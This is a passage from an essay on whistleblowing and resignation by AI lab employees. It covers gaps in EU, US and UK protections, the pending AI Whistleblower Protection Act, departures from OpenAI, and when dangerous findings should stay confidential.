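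The directive still protects only reports about breaches of law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignored one might be breaking the law. But the directive doesn't protect a researcher who warns that a fully compliant model is too dangerous, or one who refuses to build it. Most frontier researchers also work outside the EU. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on British law, which protects some disclosures about dangers to health and safety even when nobody has broken the law.

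The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it breaks no law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker could take the warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and could get her job back with double back pay if the company retaliated.

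Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and a Democratic colleague had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July. Lawmakers were still arguing over its contents on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

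Even if Congress passed the act, it would protect employees for giving information, not for refusing work. This gap exists because a company can't function if any employee may refuse any lawful task that worries her. But a law could let her refuse work that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, and have the company move her to another job while someone investigates.

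Anthropic's staff gained some extra protection when the company's shares began trading in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. If a lab told investors that its models were under control while its own tests showed otherwise, the law might protect an employee who reported it.

These gaps affect what employees owe, because a duty to speak is weaker when speaking could ruin someone. But a law only changes how much employees risk by warning people, so silence is still unacceptable when the danger is grave and they can bear the consequences.

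### Do resignations leave labs to less cautious people?

Hirschman worried that the members who care most leave first. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to a dangerous release, and 50 of them resign. If a tenth of their replacements would object, the lab has 55 objectors left, and managers face about half as much resistance to the next dangerous release.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Saunders and several others noticed that a draft of the company's Preparedness Framework didn't rule out releasing a model at the "Critical" risk level, one that could endanger all of humanity. A senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. They argued for a commitment not to release "High" or "Critical" models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. Saunders writes that many or all of those who spoke up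 have since left. In 2025 OpenAI added the clause that lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Few if any of those who had spoken up were still there to oppose the change, though no one can know whether they would have prevented it.

The objection is therefore serious for employees who can change decisions. But the same case also shows its limits, because Saunders proposed other reforms to OpenAI's leaders and felt they ignored him. An employee can test whether she has real influence by trying to name a decision that went differently in the past year because of her. If she can't think of one, she isn't giving up much influence by leaving.

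This objection is weaker against resignations like Coxon's. A pretraining researcher who leaves takes away labour that was making models more powerful, even if the lab replaces some of it. And if cautious employees stay no matter what the company does, managers have no reason to fear losing them and can more easily ignore their objections.

People who leave can also be useful elsewhere. Saunders urges researchers to consider working in government or civil society, because if all the talent works inside the labs, nobody outside will be able to judge the labs' decisions. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how the race might end in disaster.

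### When should a secret stay secret?

Employees promise to keep their employer's secrets, and some of these should stay secret for the public's sake. Examples include prompts that get a model to help make a nerve agent, unfixed software flaws, and training methods that would help other developers catch up.

Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model can design a new virus. Publishing the transcript would convince the public of the danger, but it could also help people who want to make the virus. She should show it to an official body that can handle such material, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, and tell the public only that a test found a serious biological danger. The public then has to take more on trust. Independent evaluators inside a lab could help by confirming a warning without publishing the evidence.

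Even a vague warning can speed up the race. The sources for the Axios report in effect told rival developers that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far ahead of their public ones, which might lead a rival to hurry. The public probably still gained more from learning that staff doubted they could control these models than it lost from any speed-up, especially since both companies had already shown what their unreleased models could do in mathematics.

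A lab's wish to avoid embarrassment, a lower share price or stricter laws is a much weaker reason for silence. These are the company's own interests, and the people at risk never agreed to put those interests before their safety. An employee who can warn the people at risk without revealing anything dangerous is disloyal only to her employer, which had no right to ask for her silence.
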